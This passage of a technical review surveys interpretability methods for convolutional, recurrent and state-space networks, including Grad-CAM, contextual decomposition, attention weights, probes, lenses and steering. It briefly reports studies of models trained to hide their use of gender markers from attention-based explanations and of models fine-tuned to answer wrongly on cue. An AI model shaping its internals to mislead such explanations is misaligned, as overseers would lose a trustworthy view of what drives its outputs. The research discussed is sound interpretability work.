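Finally, Kakati and Puhan reset individual mechanisms to their baseline values and compared the change in the class score with each mechanism's relevance. With noise baselines, the rank correlation between the two was −0.09 for the input-dependent parameters taken together. In the explanations, the network's memory of earlier positions accounted for 30 per cent of the score difference, but removing this memory throughout the network raised the class score by 29 per cent of that difference.

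## Methods built for one architecture: class activation maps, LSTM decomposition and attention weights

LRP works on any network whose layers have propagation rules, but other methods use a feature that only some networks have. Class activation maps rely on convolutional layers preserving the layout of the image, two decompositions rely on the LSTM's equations, and attention-based explanations use weights that the network already computes.

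### Class activation maps

Many older image networks end in fully connected layers, where every unit draws on every position of the image. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, replaced these layers with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average, and a single layer of weights. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ the number of positions, and $w^c_k$ the weight of map $k$ for class $c$. Without a constant term, the class score is

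$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j}\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The bracket on the right gives one number for each position. These numbers form the class activation map (CAM), which the user enlarges to image size. The numbers sum to the class score, so CAM satisfies completeness over the positions of the last convolutional layer. Computing the map does not require gradients.

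However, CAM requires the network to end in global average pooling. Zhou and colleagues removed layers from three existing networks, added a new convolutional layer and the pooling, and trained the modified networks further on 1.3 million photographs. The share of images whose top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent for VGGnet, from 31.9 to 35.0 per cent for GoogLeNet, and from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent for AlexNet. Adding two more convolutional layers to AlexNet reduced its error to 44.9 per cent. CAM is therefore post-hoc only for networks that already end in global average pooling, and for any other network it explains a modified, slightly less accurate version.

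### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM removes this restriction by using gradients in place of the weights $w^c_k$. It works as follows:

1. Choose a convolutional layer, usually the last, and an output $y^c$, usually the raw score of a class.
2. Compute the derivative of $y^c$ with respect to every value in the layer's feature maps.
3. Average the derivatives over each map to get one weight per map, $\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$.
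4. Add up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative totals to zero:

$$L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

In a network with global average pooling, the derivative is $w^c_k/Z$ at every position, and so is its average. Grad-CAM then gives the same map as CAM, without the negative values. In other networks, the gradient passes through whatever layers follow the feature maps, so the user doesn't have to change or retrain the network.

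*Grad-CAM* tests how well its method and CAM locate objects on VGG-16 by drawing a box around the highlighted region and comparing it with a box drawn by a person. Grad-CAM had an error of 56.5 per cent for the top prediction, against 57.2 per cent for CAM. Over the top five predictions, CAM's error was slightly lower, at 45.1 per cent against 46.4 per cent. If a classifier recognises a hockey puck by the player's skates, a faithful map should miss the puck, so a good localisation score is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

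Grad-CAM averages the gradients over positions, which loses information when a feature counts for a class in one place and against it in another. Suppose a feature map has two positions, with values $A_1 = 4$ and $A_2 = 1$, and the later layers compute $y = A_1 - A_2 = 3$. The derivatives are 1 and −1, so their average is zero and the Grad-CAM map is zero at both positions. Multiplying each value by its own derivative gives 4 and −1, which sum to the output. Grad-CAM therefore does not satisfy completeness in general, and it works best when a feature affects the class score in much the same way wherever it appears.

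Setting negative totals to zero also removes the evidence against a class. *Grad-CAM* reports that without this step, maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and located objects less well. Losing this evidence is a drawback for a sentiment classifier, and LRP rules that keep only positive contributions have the same drawback.

The maps are also coarse. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 14 by 14 positions, so when the map is enlarged to fit a 224-by-224 image, each position covers a square 16 pixels wide. The value at that position can depend on a region 196 pixels wide, because every convolution and pooling step widens the area that a unit draws on. A bright spot over a dog's ear shows where the layer responded, though the pixels that caused the response may lie well outside the spot. Earlier layers give finer maps, but *Grad-CAM* found that these separate the classes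 less well.

### Text and time series with one-dimensional convolutions

A one-dimensional convolution keeps the order of its input, so the same formula works with a single index $t$ for the position. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data* (Rojat, Puget and colleagues, 2021) describes three groups that used CAM this way, on a repository of more than 80 time-series collections, recordings of surgeons' movements and X-ray diffraction data. The resulting curve shows which stretch of the series raised the score for a class. All three needed networks with global average pooling. With standard convolutions, the first layer also sums the signals from all sensors, so the curve has one value per time step rather than a separate value for each sensor.

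Grad-CAM can be applied to Kim's text network, but because of max pooling, its map can highlight words that did not affect the output. Suppose a filter with a weight of 1 responds with 5 to "terrible", with 4 to "awful" and with 0 at eight other positions. Max pooling keeps only the 5, so the derivative of the output is 1 at that position and 0 at the other nine, which averages to 0.1. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by this average and gives 0.5 to "terrible" and 0.4 to "awful", although the network discarded the response to "awful". This result may suit a user who wants to know where the filter found evidence, but it is unreliable for identifying what determined the output.

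Because Kim's filters have different widths, getting a score for each word requires computing a map for each width, spreading its values over the words in each window and adding the results.

### Why a hidden state gives no such map

An LSTM's hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_T$, laid out in order, resemble a set of one-dimensional feature maps, one for each entry of the vector, so a user can apply Grad-CAM to them. But each position in Kim's feature maps depends on at most five words, whereas $h_t$ depends on every word up to $t$. In a bidirectional network, the combined state at each position depends on the entire text.

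When Grad-CAM is applied to the hidden states of a recurrent network, it counts the same information again at every step that carries it. Let $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$ with $h_0 = 0$, where the output is $h_3$ and the inputs are 1, 0 and 0. All three hidden states are 1, and the derivative of the output with respect to each is also 1, because each state passes unchanged to the next. Grad-CAM therefore gives every step a score of 1, although only the first input was nonzero. The scores sum to 3, while the output is 1.

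Grad-CAM can still work with a recurrent network if the gradient passes through it to convolutional feature maps. *Grad-CAM* applies the method to systems in which a convolutional network processes a photograph and an LSTM writes the caption. The gradient of a word in the caption goes back through the LSTM to the photograph's feature maps, which have a spatial layout. The resulting map shows which part of the photograph prompted the word, but not which earlier words did.

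### Cell decomposition: what survives the forget gates

To score the words that an LSTM reads, one has to separate what the hidden state has mixed. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, start from the sum over words that makes up the final cell state. Let $F_t$ be the product of the forget gates after step $t$, and $w$ the weights of a class. The score of word $t$ is

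$$a_t = w\cdot\Big(o_T \odot \big[\tanh(F_t \odot c_t) - \tanh(F_{t-1}\odot c_{t-1})\big]\Big).$$

The first tanh contains what survives to the end from the cell state just after word $t$ is read, and the second contains what survives from the state just before it. When the scores are added up, neighbouring terms cancel and leave $w \cdot h_T$, so cell decomposition satisfies completeness apart from the final layer's constant.

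Murdoch and Szlam also tried a version without the forget gates, which scores a word by the change from $\tanh(c_{t-1})$ to $\tanh(c_t)$. For example, a cell might hold a single number, with an open output gate and a class weight of 1. The first word sets the cell to 1. At the second word, the forget gate is 0.1 and the word adds 0.5, so the cell ends at 0.6 and the output is 0.54. The version without forget gates assigns 0.76 to the first word, even though the forget gate removed 90% of that word's contribution to the cell, and −0.22 to the second. Cell decomposition assigns 0.10 and 0.44. Murdoch and Szlam found that the simpler version often gave high scores to irrelevant words, and that the gap between the two methods was larger on long reviews.

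But cell decomposition treats gates as fixed, so it leaves out the effect a word has on the output through them. In the example, the forget gate at step 2 depends on the second word. If a different word had left the gate at 0.9, the output would have been 0.89 instead of 0.54. The second word therefore reduced the output by 0.35 through the gate, and its score doesn't include this reduction. The LRP rule that gives all relevance to the signal has the same limitation.

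The scores also depend on word order, independently of the gates, because tanh flattens as its input moves away from zero. If two words each add 2 to the cell and the forget gates stay at 1, the first word gets $\tanh(2) = 0.96$ and the second gets $\tanh(4) - \tanh(2) = 0.04$.

Murdoch and Szlam used the scores to find short phrases that consistently favoured one answer, and built a classifier that only searches for these phrases. It answered 74.3 per cent of questions about films correctly, compared with 80.1 per cent for the LSTM. This is decent evidence that the scores contain information about the network, but each phrase's score is an average over many documents, so errors in individual explanations can cancel out.

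The formula is specific to the LSTM. The GRU has no separate cell state, so Poerner and colleagues had to use a different formula, which multiplies the hidden state by later update gates and has no final tanh or output gate.

### Contextual decomposition: a phrase and everything else

Cell decomposition gives no score to interactions between words. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, addressed this with contextual decomposition. The user picks a phrase, and the method splits every hidden state and cell state into two parts,

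$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t,$$

where $\beta$ is meant to come from the phrase alone and $\gamma$ contains the rest, including all interactions between the phrase and its context. The phrase's score for a class is $w\cdot\beta_T$.

At each step, a gate or cell input is a curved function of a sum, and the sum has separate terms for the current word, the phrase's part of the previous hidden state, the remainder of that state, and a constant. The method first writes the function's value as a sum of contributions from these terms. For two terms, the contribution of $y_1$ is

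$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big],$$

which averages over the two orders in which the terms can be added, as a Shapley value does. In the example of two words that each add 2, both now get 0.50. The method then multiplies out each product of gate and signal and sorts the resulting terms into $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

Suppose that, when an LSTM reads the second word of "not good", the contributions to one input gate and its cell input are these:

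| | Input gate | Cell input |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Constant | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 0.9 | −0.5 |

The cell receives $0.9 \times (-0.5) = -0.45$. If the chosen phrase is "good", $\beta$ is the sum of the products of that word's contributions with each other and with the constant, $(0.4 + 0.2) \times 0.5 = 0.30$. For "not", $\beta$ is $(0.3 + 0.2) \times (-1.0) = -0.50$, and for "not good" it is the cell's full input, $-0.45$. Subtracting the two single-word scores from the score of the whole phrase gives the interaction between the words, $-0.25$.

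So "good" has a positive score inside a negative phrase. Murdoch and colleagues give a real example from a negative review, "used to be my favorite". Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, whereas gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and cell decomposition all scored "favorite" as negative or neutral. They regard this as a failure of the other methods, but those methods may measure something different. Contextual decomposition estimates what the phrase contributes by itself. Occlusion measures the effect of removing a word, so a negative score for "favorite" is correct if the network's output becomes less negative without it.

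The interaction scores are more clearly new. Murdoch and colleagues searched film reviews for negations of positive phrases, such as "isn't very interesting", and of negative phrases, such as "isn't a bad film". Their interaction scores clearly separated the two groups, while the scores from occlusion overlapped around zero.

### What contextual decomposition misses

The two parts always sum to the hidden state, but the scores of single words may not sum to the output, because each score leaves out the word's interactions with other words. In the example they sum to −0.20 instead of −0.45. A word that mainly changes the effect of other words can get a small score, and the user can find its influence only by also scoring longer phrases.

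The split doesn't fully separate the phrase from its context either. Murdoch and colleagues found no improvement from decomposing the output gate, so they left it intact, and it multiplies $\beta$ by a value that depends on the whole text. The average over orders also makes the phrase's contribution depend on the context. A cell contribution of 2 becomes 0.96 after the tanh if it is alone, but only 0.50 if the context contributes another 2. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) calls the decomposition an approximation for similar reasons, and identifies the division of credit between a phrase and its interactions as another source of error.

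Each phrase needs its own pass through the network. A 20-word sentence contains 210 phrases of consecutive words, and the original method includes no way to choose which to examine. Arras and colleagues noted in 2019 that it was still unclear how to compute the scores for recurrent networks other than the LSTM.

### Carrying the decomposition over to convolutional networks

Two groups extended contextual decomposition to convolutional networks in 2018. A convolution splits easily into a part $\beta$ from the chosen features and a part $\gamma$ from the rest. At a max pooling layer, both groups select the position with the largest total $\beta + \gamma$ and keep the two parts at that position. They handle constants and rectifiers differently.

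Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, stayed close to the LSTM version, putting constants into the remainder and averaging over orders at each rectifier. Their networks read a word letter by letter and predicted grammatical features such as gender and tense. To check the method, they added an artificial character to Spanish words that indicated whether the word was singular. The character always had the highest score when it indicated this perfectly, and other letters received the credit when it was uninformative.

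They then compared a convolutional network with a bidirectional LSTM on Finnish, Spanish and Swedish. The two were about equally accurate, and for most words the highest-scoring letters included the ending that a linguist had marked. In the Swedish plural "kronor", the convolutional network's top pair of letters was the ending "or", whereas the LSTM's was "k" and "r". The LSTM may have combined the stem with the ending, or the decomposition may be less accurate on an LSTM. Comparing the scores with a linguist's markings cannot show which explanation is right.

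Godin and colleagues also examined why the convolutional network correctly classified some Spanish words ending in "-a" as not feminine. In the verb "gusta", the stem "gust" had a negative score that outweighed the ending's positive score. They concluded that the network generally classifies such words correctly when the negative evidence is strong enough. The difference in negative scores between correctly and wrongly classified words had a p-value of 0.070, so their conclusion is plausible but weakly supported.

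Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, first developed nearly the same rules but found that they did badly on deep image networks. The maps for VGG-16 were noisy, and some scores became unrealistically large in parts of the image that should not have mattered. They made two changes. Constants are now divided between the two parts in proportion to the absolute sizes of their weighted sums, and a rectifier treats the chosen patch as if nothing else were present:

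$$\beta' = \max(0,\beta), \qquad \gamma' = \max(0,\beta+\gamma) - \max(0,\beta).$$

If a patch contributes −3 to a unit and the rest contributes 2, the unit is inactive. The averaging rule gives the patch −1 and the rest 1, while the new rule gives both zero. If the patch contributes 2 and the rest −3, the unit is still inactive, but the new rule gives the patch 2 where averaging gives 1, so the change doesn't reduce every score. The evidence for the new rule is that its maps look more sensible, and it made little difference on the smaller networks for film reviews and handwritten digits.

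Contextual decomposition still runs on a deep convolutional network, and its two parts still sum to the output, but it uses different rules than on an LSTM. This makes explanations of the two networks harder to compare, because a difference between them may come from the networks or from the rules.

Singh and colleagues also dealt with the number of possible phrases. Their agglomerative version scores single features, then repeatedly adds neighbouring words or pixels where the interaction is large, and displays the resulting tree. They showed eleven graduate students explanations of a good network and of a copy with some weights shuffled. On ImageNet photographs, the students picked the better network more often than chance only when they saw the trees, but the advantage over the other methods was not statistically significant (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15).

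The tree-building step doesn't depend on the decomposition and has transferred to other architectures more easily. Singh and colleagues note that it works with any method of scoring groups of features. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reports that HEDGE, a later method that splits a text from the top down, has been used to explain LSTMs, convolutional networks and the transformer BERT. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes this approach as one that applies to any neural architecture and needs no complex derivations.

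### Attention weights as explanations

Some recurrent text models don't rely on the last hidden state alone. An attention layer computes a weight $\alpha_t$ for each hidden state, with all weights positive and summing to 1, and the output is

$$y = w\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(w\cdot h_t).$$

With equal weights, this is CAM's formula for a sequence. The products on the right sum to the output, but attention-based explanations usually show only $\alpha_t$. Murdoch and colleagues objected in 2018 that these weights don't show which class a word is evidence for, and that nobody had evaluated them as explanations.

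The deeper problem is that $\alpha_t$ weights a hidden state, not a word. Suppose the states at "not" and "good" both encode the negation, so that $w\cdot h_t$ is −0.58 at "not" and −0.60 at "good". Weights of 0.9 on "not" and 0.1 on "good" give an output of −0.582, and swapping the weights gives −0.598. A display of the weights would highlight "not" in the first case and "good" in the second, although the predictions are almost the same.

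Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested how well attention weights agree with other measures of word importance. They trained bidirectional LSTMs with attention for text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They ranked the words by attention, by gradient and by the effect of leaving each word out, and found that attention generally correlated only weakly with the other two. The correlations were much stronger when they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, which suggests that the mixing of information between words in the LSTM's hidden states is a cause of the disagreement.

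They also changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of each trained network fixed. Shuffling the attention weights often barely affected the output. For each input, they then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than a small tolerance, 0.01 for classification. They measured the difference between the two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and it was often close to that limit. However, changing the weights had a large effect when the task was to detect diabetes in medical records, where a few words are decisive.

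Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that weights invented for one input are not weights the network would have computed, and that the existence of another explanation does not make the original one wrong. They proposed several checks:

- They trained models with all attention weights fixed to be equal. On some of the tasks this hardly reduced accuracy, so attention was doing little there and those tasks could not show whether it explains anything.
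- They retrained the same model from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies without any adversary.
- They trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention, instead of searching for new weights one input at a time.
- They transferred attention weights to a simple model that processes each word separately. The original weights helped this model more than equal weights did, and the adversarial weights generally did worse than the original ones.

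The last result suggests that trained attention contains information about which words matter for the task. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since useful weights need not describe how the LSTM arrived at its own output. Jain and Wallace's experiments are also limited, because gradients and leaving out words have their own errors on LSTMs, so a weak correlation between attention and these methods does not show which ranking is wrong.

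Later work settled part of the dispute. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to put very little attention on words such as gender markers while still using them for the prediction. A low weight therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores a word. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found that an LSTM's hidden states at different positions tend to be very similar, which allows the weights to change without changing the output. When they trained LSTMs to keep these states more distinct, the attention weights agreed better with other measures of importance. This remedy requires a new network, as CAM's pooling layer did, so it doesn't make the attention weights of an LSTM already in use more reliable.

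## Reading internal states instead of inputs: units, probes and lenses

An attribution shows which words or pixels drove an output, but not what information the network held while computing it. When an LSTM reads "The film was not good", an attribution method gives "not" a score, whereas someone who examines the hidden state just after "not" can test whether that state records a negation. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) calls explanations of single predictions local and accounts of what a network's layers represent global. Methods that read internal states need only the vectors that the network computes. They don't have to divide credit between a gate and a signal, which was the main obstacle to attribution in LSTMs and Mamba.

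### Single units

For convolutional networks, a common way to find out what a unit responds to is activation maximisation. It starts from a random image and adjusts the pixels to solve

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\,[f(x) - R(x)],$$

where $f(x)$ is the unit's activation and $R(x)$ a penalty for unnatural images, without which the result is often unrecognisable. Du and colleagues report that in networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the higher layers go beyond corners and object parts and have units that respond to whole objects or even scenes. One unit can respond to both human and animal faces, so a single image per unit may give too narrow an idea of its role.

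Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) point out in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* that this method doesn't carry over to text, because words are discrete and can't change gradually as pixels can. Researchers instead recorded the activity of units in recurrent networks as the networks processed ordinary text. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. The value of one cell started high on each line and fell with every character, so it tracked the length of the line. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or rose in value with the indentation of the code. The quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, although training passed the error signal back through only 100 steps. Karpathy and colleagues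 suggest that such cells first develop on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones.

These cells are striking but unusual, since most units had no recognisable meaning. A match between a cell and a pattern doesn't prove that the network uses the cell. Showing that would require changing the cell's value and checking whether the network still predicts the closing quotation mark.

*LSTMVis* (2016), a visualisation tool, made the interpretation easier to check by using an artificial language of nested brackets and digits. Each digit had to match the current nesting depth, so a good network had to track it, and several hidden units followed that depth.

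For each word in a text collection, Ming and colleagues averaged the change in the LSTM's cell state, $c_t - c_{t-1}$, over all occurrences of the word. In an LSTM with 600 cells per layer, "he" and "she" produced similar average changes and "for" a very different one. But almost every word changed almost every unit, so no single unit held much of the information. Averaging also hides context, because it combines "good" after "not" with "good" after "very".

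Single units are more informative in a network that is both convolutional and recurrent. A ConvLSTM replaces the LSTM's matrix products with convolutions, so each channel of its hidden state is a grid. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied a three-layer ConvLSTM that runs three times before each move in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. Earlier work had used linear probes to find the network's plans, while *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reads them directly from individual channels.

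### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from a network's internal vector $h$:

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b).$$

The researcher runs the network on labelled examples, stores the vectors, and fits only $w$ and $b$. If the probe does well on new examples, the layer holds the property in a form that a linear function can extract.

A probe can recover information from a hidden state even if the network doesn't use that information. If $h = (x_1, x_2)$ and the output is $x_1$, a probe can recover $x_2$ perfectly, although $x_2$ has no effect on the output. A correct attribution would give $x_2$ zero. The two results are compatible because attribution measures effects on the output, while the probe measures what can be recovered from $h$.

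Probes need only a vector from the architecture, and they had already spread from one architecture to another before anyone tried them on Mamba. Earlier work extracting predictions from the middle layers of ResNet, a convolutional image network, partly inspired the tuned lens for transformers.

### Three transformer tools on Mamba and RWKV

Paulo and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI, took three tools developed on transformers and applied them to recurrent language models in 2024. They compared the following models, where m and b stand for millions and billions of parameters:

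| Tool | Recurrent models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned lens | Mamba 790m, 1.4b and 2.8b; RWKV-v4 3b | Pythia |
| Linear probes | Mamba 2.8b | BTLM 3b |
| Activation addition | Mamba 2.8b; RWKV-v5 7b | BTLM 3b; Llama 2 7b |

All these models have a residual stream, a running vector for each position in the text to which every layer adds its result: $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$. At the end, the model normalises this vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens skips the remaining layers and applies the final step to an intermediate vector. The tuned lens first passes the vector through a linear map and adds a constant, both fitted separately for each layer so that the prediction comes close to the model's final one:

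$$\text{logit lens: } \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U, \qquad \text{tuned lens: } \mathrm{LayerNorm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U.$$

Paulo and colleagues measured the perplexity of the predictions. A perplexity of 10 means the prediction is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. On the recurrent models, as on transformers, the tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth.

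Both lenses had higher perplexity in Mamba's early layers than in those of the other models. Mamba has tied embeddings, so the same matrix turns tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into token scores at the end. Near the first layer, the residual stream is still close to the embedding of the current token, so the lens mostly returns that token instead of the next one. RWKV-v4 is also recurrent but has separate matrices, and its early perplexity was much lower, so tied embeddings explain Mamba's result better than recurrence does.

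A low perplexity still doesn't show that the model had computed its prediction by that layer. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes lenses as observational, and reports the concern that a tuned lens can "skip ahead" because it is trained to match the final output. The fitted map may learn to predict that output from cues that the model processes only in later layers.

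This result may not extend to every recurrent network, because the lens relies on residual blocks that normalise their input. Mamba and RWKV share these blocks with modern transformers, but a classic LSTM lacks them. The lens also reads the residual stream, not the recurrent state that carries information from one token to the next.

### Recovering answers that the model does not give

To test probes, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models on eleven yes-or-no tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". They trained the probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is chance).

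The six probing methods averaged between 0.71 and 0.78 on Mamba, and between 0.66 and 0.75 on the transformer. (The paper's summary table lists one transformer result as 0.52, but that method's results on the individual tasks average about 0.70.) So Mamba's internal vectors held information about the correct answer even when its output was wrong. An attribution for the same output might well highlight "Bob", which would explain the error but not show that the internal vectors still held information about the correct answer.

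The averages combine very different results across tasks. On Mamba, a probe based on the difference between the two class means scored 0.98 for sentiment but only 0.49 for modular addition and 0.52 for squaring. The model itself scored only 0.59 on hard modular addition questions with "Alice", so there was little for the probe to find. For squaring the model scored 0.77, so the probe failed to detect something the model could compute. The transformer's probes did about as badly on both tasks.

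Probes trained without labels were less reliable. Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation, scored 0.71 on Mamba when trained on the easy "Alice" questions, but only 0.54 when trained on data from all the contexts. The transformer's score dropped nearly as much, from 0.70 to 0.54, so recurrence doesn't seem to be the cause.

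### Activation addition

Activation addition changes an internal vector and measures the effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues used the contrastive version, which averages the residual stream over answers that show a behaviour $z$ and over answers that do not, and takes the difference:

$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \neg z].$$

They added this steering vector to the residual stream, usually with a multiplier between −3 and 3, and measured how the probability of the behaviour changed on two-choice questions. The seven behaviours included hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear).

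Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 on Mamba (for survival instinct) and 0.2 on BTLM (for hallucination). Several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, barely changed. RWKV-v5 also responded less than Llama 2 on those two behaviours, but its responses were more consistent across layers. All these figures come from the best layer for each multiplier, so they show what steering can achieve when the best layer is already known.

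Recurrent models also have a state that can be modified. Paulo and colleagues computed the same difference for this state and added it there, which also steered both models. Combining the two interventions helped slightly, but by less than the sum of their separate effects, probably because changing the residual stream already alters the state. In one example, they modified RWKV's state once, just before it replied to an English request for a story about dogs, and the model wrote the story in French.

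Steering gives causal evidence that a probe can't, because it changes the model's output. But it doesn't show that the model normally uses the steering vector's direction to produce the behaviour.

### Circuits in recurrent models

The 2024 transfer study did not test circuit methods, which trace how specific components of a network work together to compute an output. It also left out convolution-based state-space models, as *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (2026) notes.

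Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, looked for induction in Mamba. Induction is the mechanism by which a transformer continues a repeated sequence. If "Ada Lovelace" has occurred once, the model finds the earlier "Ada" when "Ada" comes up again and predicts "Lovelace". They found a circuit with a similar structure in Mamba, but Mamba writes a token's information into its recurrent state one position late. The short convolution before the state-space layer presumably makes this possible, since it mixes neighbouring positions. Anyone who reads the state position by position could therefore attribute information to the wrong token.

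*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) found a larger difference in associative recall, a task in which a model receives key-value pairs and must return the value for a given key. Transformers and Based, a recurrent design, solved the task fully, and Mamba came close. But interventions on the models' internal vectors suggested that transformers and Based store each association in the context by induction, whereas Mamba and the other state-space models compute it only at the last position, in a single layer.

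This seems to conflict with the induction circuit that Wang and colleagues found in Mamba, but the two studies may have examined different behaviour, since one analysed language models and the other a synthetic recall task. Either way, similar accuracy is poor evidence of a similar mechanism, so researchers can't assume that a circuit found in a transformer also exists in a recurrent model.

### Sparse autoencoders

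A layer can represent more concepts than it has units by spreading each over many units, which would explain why most single units have no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these concepts. An encoder turns the vector $h$ into a much longer list of feature values, of which only a few are nonzero, and a decoder reconstructs $h$ from them. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) gives a version that keeps only the $k$ largest values:

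$$c = \mathrm{TopK}(S_E(h)), \qquad \hat h = S_D(c).$$

Researchers then label each feature by the texts that activate it most.

Wang and colleagues found that most features in Mamba had a similar counterpart in a transformer. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) claim that 99.98 per cent of features in Mamba-130m align with one in the transformer Pythia-70m. They ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and matched each Mamba feature to the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard score, which is the number of tokens that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one.

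Their figures don't support the claim. The highest score for any pair was 0.41, so even the best-matched features were active together on less than half of the tokens that activated either. Nagaraj and colleagues set the threshold for alignment at 0.35 after looking at the range of scores, and did not compare them with scores for random pairs. Two unrelated features that are each active on 52 per cent of tokens would reach 0.35 by chance. Sparse autoencoder features should be active far less often, but the scores are hard to interpret without the features' activation rates.

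An autoencoder for the residual stream also can't replace what a model writes into a matrix-valued recurrent state. In Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer in the Qwen3.5 language models, each token adds a matrix $k_t v_t^\top$, the product of two vectors. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained an autoencoder whose features have this form, then replaced the model's write with the most active feature. On the smallest Qwen3.5 model, this changed the output less than deleting the write did at 92.4 per cent of 4,851 positions. A random feature usually did worse than deletion, so the direction of the replacement mattered. The same test succeeded at 88.1 per cent of positions on Mamba-2.

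This promising result did not hold on a larger Qwen3.5 model, where replacement did no better than chance. When Young retrained the autoencoder from other random starting points, fewer than 1 per cent of individual features reappeared, so a label for one feature may describe a single training run more than the language model.

It is also unclear how much sparse autoencoders add to simpler probes. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which autoencoder features did not consistently beat linear baselines. On Mamba, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) rates the link to the task only slightly higher for groups of autoencoder features (0.87) than for groups found with linear probes (0.82).

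### SHAP values for sparse-autoencoder features

Attribution methods can score internal features instead of words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tests whether such scores predict the effect of changing those features. The experiments used GPT-2 Small, a transformer, with an autoencoder of 32,768 features at layer 7, and sentences from SST-2 film reviews.

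The experiment had these steps:

1. Train a probe to predict a sentence's sentiment from the autoencoder features.
2. Compute SHAP values for each feature's contribution to the probe's output, and average them over 2,000 sentences.
3. Increase one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measure the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.
4. Compare the two rankings over 116 features, once by size (importance) and once with the sign (direction).

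| Probe | Rank correlation, importance | Rank correlation, direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |

The correlations for importance were modest but statistically significant. The correlations for direction were not significant, so the average SHAP value did not reliably indicate whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". On the neural-network probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed much better with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that any of them is faithful.

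The failure on direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems. For a linear probe with weight $w_j$, the average SHAP value of feature $j$ is $w_j(\bar x_j - \mu_j)$, where $\bar x_j$ is the feature's mean over the test sentences and $\mu_j$ its mean over 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same collection, so the difference is close to zero and its sign is largely due to chance. The probe's weights alone had a correlation of 0.410 for direction. SHAP values for single sentences also predicted direction better than the averages did, though still weakly, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 among active features.

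The comparison also involves two different functions, because SHAP explained the probe while the intervention changed GPT-2's next-word prediction. A perfect explanation of the probe could still fail this test if the probe relied on features that GPT-2 does not use for that prediction.

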